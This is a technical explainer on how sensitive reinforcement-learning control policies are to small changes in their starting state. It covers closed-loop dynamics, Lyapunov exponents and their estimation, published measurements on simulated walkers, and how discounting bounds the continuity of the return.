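# How far a learned policy tolerates changes in its starting state: sensitivity, stability margins and robustness metrics in reinforcement learning

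## Policies, closed loops and changes to the starting state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act over many steps to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers use it to train controllers for robots and vehicles, among other things. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each situation. A policy can work well from one starting position and behave quite differently from another very close to it. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) tested a trained policy on a simulated two-legged walker, changing only the starting angle of the torso, by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The runs diverged after about 50 steps and ended with clearly different total rewards. The simulator and the policy were both deterministic, so the starting angle alone accounts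 for the difference.

Smaller and older controllers have the same weakness. *Optimized Look-Ahead Tree Policies* (2012) trained several kinds of policy to control an inverted pendulum from one fixed starting state, then tested them from states across the pendulum's range. After a small change in the starting state, the neural-network policies could earn much less reward than a reference policy.

### States, policies and returns

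The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Its *state* s holds everything about the environment that bears on what happens next; for a pendulum, that means the angle and the angular velocity. At each step the policy takes in the state and puts out an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and pays out a number, the *reward*. An *episode* is one run of this loop, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

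G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps further on counts for about 37 percent of its face value.

A simulator typically draws an episode's first state at random from a *starting-state distribution*, such as a standing pose plus small random offsets. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the goal of training as the highest *expected* discounted return, an average over starts and any other randomness. A policy that fails from one start in a thousand may lose very little expected return, so training may do little to correct that failure. Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, point out that training for return neither establishes which starts lead to the goal nor guarantees that the system will stay there after reaching it.

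Suppose now that both the policy π and the environment are deterministic, and write T(s, a) for the state that follows s after action a. Putting the policy into T removes the action from view:

f(s) = T(s, π(s))

This map, f, is the *closed loop*. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (Nasir and Zenati, 2025) treats it as an autonomous dynamical system, meaning that the current state alone determines the next one. The starting state s₀ therefore determines the whole trajectory, f(s₀), f(f(s₀)) and so on. The reward does not appear in f.

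Many algorithms train a policy that samples actions from a learned distribution, but people often evaluate the policy using its mean action, which makes f deterministic again. If randomness remains, two runs from the same start will differ. Comparing two starts fairly then requires comparing their distributions of outcomes or using the same random draws for both runs.

### A system small enough to compute by hand

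A one-dimensional example is enough to show most of what matters. The *plant*, control engineers' word for the thing under control, is

s' = 2s + u

where s is a single number, s' is its next value and u is the action. The goal is s = 0. With no action the state doubles at every step. The policy is

u = −1.5s + 0.5s³

Nobody trained this policy. It stands in for a learned one, and its cubic term gives it a common fault, which is that it works near the goal and fails further out. Substituting it into the plant gives the closed loop

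f(s) = 0.5s + 0.5s³ = s · (1 + s²)/2

Each step therefore multiplies the state s by (1 + s²)/2. When |s| is below 1, this factor is below 1 and decreases as the state shrinks, so the state converges to 0. At s = ±1 the factor is 1 and the state does not change. When |s| is above 1, the state grows without limit.

| Step | Start 0.9 | Start 0.99 | Start 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
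| 1 | 0.8145 | 0.980 | 1.020 |
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.961 | 1.041 |
| 3 | 0.494 | 0.924 | 1.084 |
| 4 | 0.307 | 0.857 | 1.180 |
| 6 | 0.086 | 0.576 | 2.109 |
| 8 | 0.022 | 0.220 | 97.8 |

The runs starting at 0.99 and 1.01 are hard to tell apart for the first few steps, and someone who stopped watching at step 3 might well call both fine. The policy causes the later split. To bring a positive state closer to 0, the action has to be more negative than −s, because the plant doubles the state at each step. This policy pushes inward hardest at s = 1, where u = −1, and its push weakens beyond that point. Past s = √3, about 1.73, it pushes outward. A network trained only on starts near 0 could easily learn a policy with this shape, since training would not have penalised its output at s = 1.5.

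### Five things that can change

An *initial-state perturbation* is a single change to s₀ that leaves T and π unchanged. The system then follows the same map f from a different starting point. Robustness researchers also study several other changes, and the names overlap heavily.

With *observation noise*, the policy receives something other than the true state. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) model this as a policy that acts on a false state while the environment's next state depends on the true one. Much of the work on adversarial attacks calls this a "state perturbation", although only the observation changes. Wang and Liu (2025) distinguish their problem from that usage in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*. They alter the starting state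 itself, for instance by leaving an onion on a kitchen counter in the cooking game Overcooked before play begins, and they alter nothing afterwards.

*Action noise* affects the policy's output. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) describes an agent that attempts one action but carries out another because of a disturbance. *Changed dynamics* means a different T, such as a heavier robot. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rightly separates these cases, testing one set of policies on noisy observations, noisy actions and altered body mass in turn. Noisy actions and changed dynamics can overlap, though. If an actuator always delivers 90 percent of its command, one can call that an action error or a new plant. Tariq and colleagues treat such a fault as the same policy in a different closed loop.

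The last kind is a change to the *policy parameters*, the numbers inside the network. Training changes them constantly. Deployment can also change them in effect, when the hardware runs the same learned parameters at lower numerical precision. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) puts these cases in a separate category.

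The example can show all five. In each row the unperturbed system starts at 0.9 and converges.

| Kind of change | Change made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Start at 1.01 | State runs away |
| Observation | First reading is 0.6, true state is 0.9 | Next state is 1.008, then runs away |
| Action | First action arrives 0.2 too high | Next state is 1.0145, then runs away |
| Dynamics | Plant multiplies by 2.2 instead of 2 | Convergence only for \|s\| below 0.775 |
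| Policy parameters | −1.4 in place of −1.5 | Convergence only for \|s\| below 0.894 |

All five cases end in failure. A bad start, reading or action moves the state past the boundary, which stays at 1, while a new plant or policy moves the boundary inward past the state, which stays at 0.9. Knowing how far a start lies from the boundary helps directly with the first three cases but helps little with the other two.

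Published taxonomies classify changed starting states differently, so evidence about them may appear under other headings. Wibowo and colleagues treat the starting-state distribution as one of five components that can shift, and they count it only at reset because the dynamics produce every later state. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust training methods, lists six sources of change but has no separate entry for the starting state. It classifies an external push as a change in dynamics and a relocated object as a change in "semantics". An earlier benchmark, *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), sorts disruptions into observation, action and environment, and lets each act at every step or once per episode.

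Perturbing a start is also different from shifting the distribution of starts. The starts 0.99 and 1.01 could both come from the training distribution, yet an episode from one could succeed and an episode from the other fail.

### Pushes and misreadings as new starts

The running example is *time-invariant*, meaning that the same f applies at every step. If a push moves the state from s to s + d in the middle of an episode, the state then evolves exactly as it would in an episode that began at s + d. In the trajectory that starts at 0.9, a push of +0.4 at step 2 moves the state from 0.677 to 1.077, and the system does not recover. The same push at step 4 moves the state from 0.307 to 0.707, and the system recovers.

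The robot-training code published with Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, treats a push as a change in the robot's state. The push function adds a random amount to the robot's velocity and writes the result into the simulation, without computing a force. The functions that reset a robot for a new episode also add random amounts to a default position and velocity.

The equivalence fails if the state leaves something out. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the state of the world from the agent's internal state, which the agent updates from its observations. A policy with memory carries a record of the steps before the push, whereas a fresh episode starts with the memory blank, so the state in f has to include the memory. It may also need to include time. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds time to the state for tasks with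 a fixed horizon. In such a task, a push ten steps before the deadline leaves only ten steps for recovery.

Even where the equivalence holds, a push can produce states in which no episode would normally begin. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) moved the target object by up to 5 centimetres along each axis in two simulated robot-arm tasks, either at the start or partway through. The policies coped well with the early displacement but only somewhat with the late one. One plausible reason is that by step 20 or step 50 the arm is already committed to the object's old position, so the policy in effect starts again from an unfamiliar and difficult arrangement of arm and object.

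A misreading becomes a state perturbation after one step. If the true state is s and the policy receives s + e, the next state is T(s, π(s + e)) instead of f(s). If the sensor then works again, the system follows f from the displaced state. In the example, reading 0.9 as 0.6 is an error of 0.3 and displaces the next state by about 0.19. The ratio of displacement to error depends on the slope of the policy. For small errors, it is 1.5 near s = 0 and less than a third near s = 0.9. Young and Pugeault rely on this link when they argue from perturbed states that a single noisy observation can be dangerous.

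Persistent errors differ from a one-time change to the starting state. Zhang and colleagues note that a fixed policy combined with a fixed pattern of false readings is equivalent to a single new policy, which creates a new closed loop. A system that tolerates one push also may not tolerate many. Starting from rest at 0, the running example recovers from any single push smaller than 1. If it is pushed by 0.2 at every step, however, it gradually moves outward, slows down near 0.58, and passes 1 after about 35 steps.

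### Four meanings of "robust to the start"

Calling a policy robust to its starting state can mean that trajectories from nearby starts converge, that the return hardly changes, that the task still succeeds, or that the policy tolerates a change of some stated size. A policy can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

Whether trajectories converge depends only on f. Those starting at 0.8 and 0.9 both end at 0, while those starting at 1.01 and 1.02 move apart. Lyapunov exponents measure the rate at which nearby trajectories converge or separate. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that the standard exponent averages over infinitesimal changes and infinite time, so a change of finite size over a limited time need not grow at that rate. Trajectories can also converge without reaching the policy's goal. Nasir and Zenati look for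 "trap" states, where a policy gets permanently stuck away from its goal, and trajectories from nearby starts can converge in the same trap.

The return depends only on the rewards collected, so it can stay steady even when trajectories diverge. When Young and Pugeault ran Dreamer V3, a well-known learning algorithm, on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, starts only 0.0001 apart led to clearly different motions. Both motions kept circling within a region of high reward, and by Young and Pugeault's measure the rewards drew together while the states separated. This divergence is a problem for someone who has to predict where the cart will be, but not for someone who cares only about the score. Returns can also differ when trajectories converge. In the running example, a start at 0.9 earns less than a start at 0.1 under any reward that falls with distance from 0.

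A start either succeeds or fails. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) defines success using a *goal set*, a target region that the system must eventually reach and then remain in. In the running example, any small interval around 0 can serve as the goal set. The starts that succeed form the region of attraction, which here is everything strictly between −1 and 1. Starts just inside this region still succeed, so their outcomes don't show how close they are to the edge.

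The size of the tolerated change is the distance from a particular start to that edge, which is 1 for a start at 0 and 0.1 for a start at 0.9. It depends on the policy, the start and how distance is measured. A single figure for a policy therefore needs to be reported with the start it refers to or the way it combines several starts. The state in this example is one number, but a walking robot's state mixes angles with velocities, so the smallest dangerous change depends on how many degrees count as much as one metre per second. Wang and Liu avoid physical units by counting the objects that somebody would have to add to the kitchen.

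## The long-run growth rate of a small perturbation

If we start the running example at 0.1 and again at 0.101, the gap between the two runs roughly halves at every step. If we start it at 1 and 1.001 instead, the gap roughly doubles at first. The *maximal Lyapunov exponent* is the average rate per step at which a very small perturbation grows or shrinks in the long run. It is the standard measure of sensitivity in the study of chaos.

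### Definition and signs

Write δ₀ for the perturbation to the start and δₜ for the gap t steps later. The exponent is

λ₁ = lim (t → ∞) lim (|δ₀| → 0) (1/t) · ln(|δₜ| / |δ₀|)

for the direction of perturbation that grows fastest. A tiny gap therefore changes by a factor of about e^(λ₁t) over t steps. The order of the limits matters. The perturbation shrinks to nothing before time runs to infinity, so the gap never becomes large enough to feel the limits of the state space.

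For a one-dimensional map the exponent is the average of ln|f′(s)| along the trajectory, where f′ is the slope of the map. In the running example

f′(s) = 0.5 + 1.5s²

At the goal the slope is 0.5 and the exponent is ln 0.5, about −0.693. At s = 1, where the state also stays put, the slope is 2 and the exponent is ln 2, about +0.693. Every start strictly between −1 and 1 ends up near 0 and spends nearly all of an infinite run there, so its exponent is also −0.693. The exponent therefore gives no information about the starting-state margin, since it is the same for a start at 0.1, which is 0.9 from the edge of the region of attraction, as for one at 0.99, which is only 0.01 from the edge.

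A state with N components has N exponents. Picture a tiny ball of starts around s₀. The closed loop deforms it into an ellipsoid, and each exponent gives the growth rate of one axis. The largest exponent determines how fast the ellipsoid lengthens, and the sum of all N determines how fast its volume changes. Young and Pugeault classify closed loops by the two signs:

| Maximal exponent | Sum of exponents | Classification |
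|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable: nearby trajectories converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic: nearby trajectories separate but stay within a limited region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable: nearby trajectories separate |

### A positive exponent without chaos

With only one state component, the sum equals the maximal exponent, so the table correctly classifies s = 1 in the running example as unstable. Suppose we add a second component v that shrinks to a tenth of its value at each step and affects nothing else. At s = 1, v = 0, the exponents are then ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.303, and their sum is about −1.61. The table now classifies the point as chaotic, although neighbouring runs still either converge to the goal or run away.

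A positive exponent at one starting state does not establish chaos, even in a bounded state space. Hunt and Ott (2015), in *Defining Chaos*, use the repelling fixed point as a reason not to define chaos by the exponent alone. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, make the same point about unstable equilibria. In one of their examples, the state is multiplied by a constant θ at every step and clipped to stay between −1 and 1. With θ = 2, the exponent at s = 0 is ln 2, but a neighbouring run doubles its distance from 0 only until it reaches 1 or −1, where it stays.

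The logistic map s′ = 4s(1 − s) is a textbook example of chaos. Almost every starting point between 0 and 1 has an exponent of ln 2, the same as the point s = 1 in the running example, but here the trajectories never leave the interval. Two trajectories that start close together separate until they no longer resemble each other, then come close again by chance and separate again.

Hunt and Ott propose a quantity, *expansion entropy*, that distinguishes these cases. It is the rate at which small volumes stretch inside a chosen region, minus the rate at which trajectories leave that region. Around s = 1 in the running example, both rates are ln 2, so the expansion entropy is zero. In the logistic map no trajectories escape, so it is ln 2. They still accept a positive exponent as a good practical definition of chaos on an *attractor*, roughly a bounded set that draws in all nearby starts and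 that a single trajectory can explore throughout. Showing that a trained policy is chaotic therefore requires positive exponents from typical starts and some evidence that the trajectories settle on such a set.

### Estimating the exponents

Simply running two nearby trajectories and measuring the gap between them works badly over long runs, because a growing gap soon reaches the size of the attractor and stops growing. *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (Skokos, 2008) reviews the standard remedy, which Benettin and colleagues published in 1980.

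1. Choose a start and attach one small perturbation vector for each state component, all of equal length and at right angles to one another.
2. Run the closed loop for a few steps from the start and from each displaced start. If the derivatives of f are available, multiply the vectors by the *Jacobian* instead, which is the matrix of slopes along the trajectory.
3. Record how much the first vector has grown. Remove from the second vector whatever part points along the first, and record the length that remains. Treat the third in the same way against the first two, and so on. This is *Gram–Schmidt orthonormalisation*.
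4. Reset every vector to its original length, attach the set to the current state and return to step 2.
5. At the end, add up the logarithms of each vector's growth factors and divide by the total number of steps. The first vector gives λ₁, the second λ₂, and so on down the list.

Resetting the lengths keeps the perturbations small. Keeping the vectors at right angles stops them all from turning towards the direction of fastest growth. *Strong Fast Invertibility and Lyapunov Exponents for Linear Systems* (2021) explains that a computer would otherwise become unable to tell them apart. Researchers who need only λ₁ can follow one vector and skip the orthogonalising. Skokos reports that derivatives proved more reliable and efficient than displaced copies, so the field largely switched to them. Even in longer runs, small integration errors can accumulate and persist through the averaging.

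The average also settles slowly, with an error that typically falls only as 1/t. From a start at 0.9, the running example gives these estimates of an exponent whose true value is −0.693:

| Steps | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | +0.37 |
| 10 | −0.28 |
| 100 | −0.65 |
| 1,000 | −0.689 |

The early estimate has the wrong sign because the slope exceeds 1 wherever |s| is above 0.577, so the gap widens before it closes. A different bias affects regular motion such as an undamped swing, where the gap may grow in proportion to time. The true exponent is then zero, but the estimate after t steps is about ln(t)/t. This is 0.007 after 1,000 steps, so an estimate of a few thousandths from a run that long is hard to distinguish from zero.

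### The measurements of 2024

Young and Pugeault applied Benettin's method to trained deep policies. They believed that they were the first to do so with the full set of exponents, which seems fair. Ramesh and Ravindran had already estimated maximal exponents for trained policies in *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using simulated arms and pendulums and measuring from the start of an episode until the policy reached its goal.

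The 2024 study covers seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated control problems. Three are simple, with four state components each: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. The other four have 18 state components each and involve legged bodies: a two-legged walker that must stand, walk or run, and a "cheetah" that must run. Young and Pugeault trained 63 policies, using three algorithms (Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3) on each task, with three random seeds for each combination of algorithm and task.

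For each policy, they took 20 starts and displaced every state component by 10⁻⁴. They ran 1,000 steps and re-orthonormalised every 10, giving 100 rounds of growth to average. The estimates levelled off within those 100 rounds and 20 starts. Their published checks do not vary the size of the displacement. They summarise the 20 starts by an interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters, so the five most sensitive starts do not influence the result. This is reasonable for describing typical behaviour but less helpful to someone worried about rare bad starts.

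They also ran each task with a baseline controller that takes no action, and found a maximal exponent of zero on every task. They conclude that the policies themselves change the stability of the system. This is correct, but the baseline is a weak comparison for the walker. Without torques a walker presumably collapses, and a body lying on the floor can hardly amplify a perturbation. Keeping perturbations from growing is harder when the policy must also hold the body upright. The running example, by contrast, is unstable with no action. Its exponent is then ln 2, and the policy lowers it to ln 0.5 near the goal.

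On the three simple tasks, SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents, which Young and Pugeault link to rewards that favour holding the system at a fixed position. Dreamer V3 produced small positive exponents on the same tasks. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms had a positive maximal exponent and a negative sum of exponents, which together indicate chaos. The values for Dreamer V3 are given below, along with the number of steps a small error takes to grow tenfold, calculated as ln(10)/λ₁. The highest possible reward is 1,000.

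| Task | Maximal exponent | Steps for tenfold growth | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | 71 | 869.5 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 0.0249 | 92 | 978.6 |
| Cart-pole, swing-up | 0.0149 | 155 | 781.4 |
| Walker, stand | 0.1688 | 14 | 973.0 |
| Walker, walk | 0.1614 | 14 | 948.6 |
| Walker, run | 0.1345 | 17 | 646.3 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.0337 | 68 | 737.7 |

For the walking task, an error of 10⁻⁴ would take about 57 steps to reach a size of 1 if it kept growing at the average rate. A sensor ten times as accurate would extend prediction by only 14 steps in an episode of 1,000. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) uses the *Lyapunov time*, 1/λ₁, as the horizon beyond which prediction becomes effectively meaningless. For the walking task, this is about six steps. The usable horizon also depends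 on how small the initial error is and how large an error the user can accept, so the Lyapunov time is better treated as a unit of time than as a fixed limit.

Unlike the other two algorithms, Dreamer V3 has a policy with memory. This memory is part of the closed loop's state, but Young and Pugeault list only physical positions and velocities as state components. The sum of exponents for Dreamer V3 may therefore describe only part of the closed loop, although growth seen in the physical state is still real.

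### Does a positive exponent make a controller fragile?

Young and Pugeault conclude from the chaos they found that the policies are "not robust controllers", because trivial changes to the state lead to very different trajectories. This follows if robustness means that nearby trajectories converge, since a policy with a positive exponent generally cannot undo even a tiny displacement. We can infer much less from the exponent about whether the robot stays upright and completes its task.

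The gap between nearby trajectories on a bounded attractor cannot grow exponentially for long, whatever the exponent, because it cannot exceed the size of the attractor. As Skokos describes it, the motion repeatedly stretches nearby trajectories apart and folds them back into the same region. Dreamer V3 on the standing task has the highest exponent in the table and one of the highest rewards. Rudd-Jones and colleagues cite the 2024 work on the difficulty of prediction but emphasize what stays predictable. In the logistic map, individual trajectories soon become unpredictable, but the share of time they spend in each part of the interval settles to a fixed distribution. A chaotic walker could likewise have an unpredictable next stride but a steady rate of falling, possibly zero.

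It could also fall often. Young and Pugeault (2026) later show, in *GIFT*, a SAC policy for a simulated humanoid that falls over during a walking episode, which they attribute to the unstable dynamics. Success at the task depends on whether the attractor, or the route to it, includes fallen states, and the exponent doesn't distinguish a fall from a harmless wobble.

*GIFT* mainly proposes a way to retrain policies, but its measurements of the original policies are the most useful follow-up to the 2024 results. Young and Pugeault used the Jacobian method this time, with 100 starts and three seeds, and compared SAC with another common algorithm, PPO. The maximum reward is again 1,000.

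| Task | SAC exponent | SAC reward | PPO exponent | PPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 0.066 | 975.7 | 0.046 | 960.5 |
| Walker, run | 0.084 | 758.8 | 0.107 | 656.2 |
| Humanoid, stand | 0.065 | 937.1 | 0.012 | 83.5 |
| Humanoid, walk | 0.192 | 919.6 | 0.012 | 27.6 |
| Humanoid, run | 0.206 | 282.1 | 0.010 | 11.8 |

PPO has the lowest exponent on every humanoid task, but it hardly does the tasks at all. A low exponent means that nearby trajectories behave alike, and they may all be failing. PPO's policies probably leave the humanoid on the ground, where small differences don't grow much. If these runs lasted 1,000 steps, like the reward tests, exponents near 0.01 are also close to the 0.007 that slow, regular drift alone can produce.

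Sensitivity can even be part of performing a task well. Ramesh and Ravindran found an exponent of 0.32 on a cart with two poles, a task that all three of their training methods solved. On three harder tasks, which two of the three methods solved, the exponents ran from 0.43 to 0.81. They work in continuous time, so these figures are not comparable with the per-step values above. They also stop measuring when the policy reaches its goal, which leaves out the balancing phase, where one would expect gaps to close. *SuPLE* (2024) describes a method that rewards a controller for seeking out sensitive states, because a pendulum is most sensitive when upright, which is where the controller should take it.

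### Gaits that differ only in timing

*Gait Switching and Enhanced Stabilization of Walking Robots with Deep Learning-based Reachability* (2024) treats the attractor of a legged robot as a periodic gait, a closed loop in state space that the robot goes round once per cycle, rather than a single resting state. Suppose a small push delays a walker by half a cycle, and the walker then resumes the same gait. Its left leg will be forward whenever an unpushed copy's right leg is, so the two states will always be far apart, even though both robots walk equally well.

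A constant delay neither grows nor shrinks, so it contributes an exponent of zero. More generally, according to Skokos, a continuous-time dissipative system that does not come to rest has at least one exponent equal to zero. Horizontal position can also contribute a zero exponent. Young and Pugeault include the torso's forward position in the walker's state, and on flat ground a walker that starts a centimetre ahead can remain a centimetre ahead, provided the policy does not react to its position. Even a perfectly regular gait would then have a maximal exponent that is zero rather than negative.

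So timing alone does not explain exponents of 0.16. Some perturbations to those gaits do grow exponentially while they are small. But timing can explain part of the large gap that remains once growth has stopped. If a slightly irregular gait lets the two walkers drift out of step, their states will look very different on a plot even when each walker is close to a normal stride.

One can avoid the problem by measuring how far a run is from the gait, instead of how far apart two runs are at the same moment. *Dynamics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Agile and Energy-Efficient Locomotion* (2026) does something like this for a one-legged hopping drone. It puts successive jumps on a common time scale, averages them into one cycle, and plots how widely the individual jumps scatter around it. A run that follows the gait but lags in time still scores well on such a test. The test doesn't give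 a growth rate for small perturbations, so it complements the exponent rather than replacing it.

### Contacts

The definition of the exponent assumes that f is differentiable, which may not hold when feet hit the ground. Suppose two copies of a walker land a thousandth of a second apart, with each foot coming down at one metre per second. In that interval one foot has stopped and the other is still moving, so their velocities differ by one metre per second. A smaller perturbation shortens the interval but doesn't reduce the velocity gap. Simulators often soften contacts, which turns the jump into a very steep slope. An estimate may then depend on whether a displacement of 10⁻⁴ is small compared with the distance over which the contact force builds up, so a check on the displacement size would have been useful.

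The evidence suggests that contacts affect the size of the exponents more than their sign. Ramesh and Ravindran excluded contacts and friction and still found clearly positive values. For SAC on the three walker tasks, Young and Pugeault obtained positive exponents from displaced copies in 2024 and from Jacobians in 2026, using a different version of the simulated tasks the second time. If the apparent growth came entirely from mistimed footfalls, the two methods could easily disagree, because the first follows small finite displacements and the second uses only local slopes. They agree on the sign, so the sensitivity is fairly secure, but the second decimal place of any exponent is less reliable.

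## How the return depends on the starting state

Two walkers that start a ten-thousandth of a unit apart can soon be in quite different poses. Whether their returns also differ depends on what the reward measures, how early the walkers separate, and how heavily the return discounts later steps.

### Divergence that leaves the return alone

A reward usually depends on only part of the state. Young and Pugeault point out that the standard reward in the humanoid walking task constrains only the torso's height, angle and speed. The humanoid can swing its arms quite differently in two runs and receive the same reward.

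Differences in reward can also cancel over time. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the state flips from x to −x at every step and the reward equals the state. Over any even number of steps, the undiscounted rewards sum to zero for every starting x, even though trajectories from different starts never get closer together.

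Two runs from different starting states have noticeably different returns only if their rewards differ, the differences don't cancel, and they occur before discounting makes them negligible. The timing depends on how quickly the runs diverge, as measured by the Lyapunov exponent, compared with how quickly the discount factor shrinks later rewards.

### Lipschitz and Hölder continuity

Write V(s) for the return from start s under a fixed policy, or the expected return if there is randomness. V is *Lipschitz continuous* if some constant C satisfies

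|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ C · |s − s′|

for all pairs of starts. The graph of V then has a maximum steepness, and halving the perturbation halves the bound on the change in return. V is *Hölder continuous* with exponent α, between 0 and 1, if

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ C · |s − s′|^α

When α = 1, this reduces to the Lipschitz condition. A smaller α allows the graph to be infinitely steep at some points. For example, the square root of |s| satisfies the condition with α = ½ and is infinitely steep at 0. Halving the bound requires a perturbation 2^(1/α) times smaller, which is four times smaller when α = ½.

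A Lipschitz return can still change steeply with the starting state. In the running example, with a reward of −|s| at each step and a discount factor of 0.99, moving the start slightly outward lowers the return by about 2 times the size of the move from a start of 0.1, 14 times from 0.9 and 135 times from 0.99. These sensitivities differ even though all three starts have the same exponent, because the return also includes the early steps, when the gap between two runs near the edge is still widening.

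### Discounting against divergence

Wang and colleagues proved the main result on this question. Take two starts a small distance δ apart, and suppose that the gap between their trajectories at step t is at most Kδe^(λt), where λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent and K is a constant. Suppose also that the reward is Lipschitz, so that a gap in state produces at most a proportional gap in reward. The difference in return is then at most a sum of terms of the form

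γᵗ · CKδ · e^(λt) = CKδ · e^((λ + ln γ)t)

From each term to the next, divergence multiplies the size by e^λ and discounting multiplies it by γ. If λ is below −ln γ, then γe^λ is less than 1 and the terms shrink. Their sum, CKδ/(1 − γe^λ), is proportional to δ, so V is Lipschitz at that starting state.

If λ is above −ln γ, the terms grow and the sum diverges. But the state space is bounded, so two rewards differ by at most some amount M. The proof therefore splits the sum at step T = ln(1/δ)/λ, roughly when the gap reaches full size.

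1. Up to step T the terms grow geometrically, so the last one dominates. Its size is proportional to δe^(λT)γ^T, which equals γ^T.
2. After step T each difference is at most M, and the discounted total is at most Mγ^T/(1 − γ).

Both parts are proportional to γ^T, and substituting for T gives

γ^T = δ^α, with α = −ln γ / λ

V is therefore Hölder continuous with exponent −ln γ/λ. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) also covers the borderline case, where γ times the largest possible growth per step (used in place of e^λ) equals 1. V is then Hölder continuous for every exponent below 1.

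No general proof can improve on this exponent, because Wang and colleagues give an example that attains it. They use the clipped system from the previous section, in which the state doubles at every step until it reaches 1 or −1 and stays there. Let the cost at each step be |s|. A run that starts at 0 stays there, so its total cost is 0. A run that starts at 2⁻²⁰, just under a millionth, reaches 1 after 20 steps and has a cost of 1 at every step from then on. With γ = 0.99, its total discounted cost is about 82.6, out of a possible 100. With γ = 0.4, which puts −ln γ above ln 2, the same start gives a total of less than five millionths.

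The running example behaves the same way at s = 1. With walls at 2 and −2 to keep the state bounded, a cost of |s| per step and γ = 0.99, the total discounted cost is about 6.6 from a start at 0.99, 100 from 1, and about 195 from 1.01. The total is mathematically continuous at 1, but a program using standard double precision would show a jump, because the total is only about 41 from the closest number below 1 that it can store. Harder and Peitz study a map with a similar layout, s′ = s^L between 0 and 1, and find that the return becomes infinitely steep at the unstable point once L reaches 1/γ.

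For γ = 0.99 the threshold −ln γ is 0.01005. Every exponent that Young and Pugeault measured for Dreamer V3 lies above it. The walking task, with an exponent of 0.1614, shows how much depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Threshold −ln γ | Guaranteed Hölder exponent | Reduction in perturbation that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 1 (Lipschitz) | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.65 | 2.9 times |
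| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.32 | 9 times |
| 0.99 | 0.01005 | 0.062 | about 68,000 times |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0062 | about 4 × 10⁴⁸ times |

Harder and Peitz also give explicit constants. With these constants, the guarantee is very weak at γ = 0.99. If gaps on the walking task grew by a factor of at most e^0.1614 (about 1.175) per step, moving the start by a ten-thousandth of the state space's width could change the discounted return by up to 60 percent of the largest possible difference.

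Wang and colleagues prove that the same exponent holds for small changes to the policy's parameters, and their experiments vary these parameters. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the objective along a line of parameters was almost straight at γ = 0.8, uneven at 0.9, and appeared to have no well-defined slope at 0.99. To estimate α from samples, they propose drawing random parameters around a chosen point with spread σ and plotting the logarithm of the objective's variance against the logarithm of σ. The slope of this plot is about 2 for a Lipschitz function and smaller for a rougher one. With γ = 0.9, they measured a slope of 1.98 for an inverted pendulum and estimated α at about 0.43 for the acrobot, a chaotic two-link arm. The same test should work on starting states, since Harder and Peitz show that Hölder continuity limits the variance of the return over random starts in the same way.

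### What the bound leaves open

The theorem limits how much the return can change, but it doesn't prove that the return changes that much anywhere. Wang and colleagues note that a constant cost satisfies all their assumptions and gives the same return from every starting state, however chaotic the dynamics. The clipped system's return is rough only at s = 0 and has a finite slope everywhere else, whereas a fractal return must be rough at nearly every starting state.

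In one family of chaotic maps, each map multiplies x by a whole number b and keeps only the fractional part, so its exponent is ln b. In *A Dichotomy for the Weierstrass-type functions*, Ren and Shen (2020) studied discounted sums along these maps with a periodic, analytic (very smooth) reward and γ above 1/b, which puts the exponent above the threshold. They proved that the return is either analytic or as rough as the bound allows. In the rough case, its graph has a *Hausdorff dimension* of 2 − α. This measure of jaggedness is 1 for a smooth curve and approaches 2 for a curve that nearly fills an area. For b = 2 and γ = 0.9, the dimension is about 1.85.

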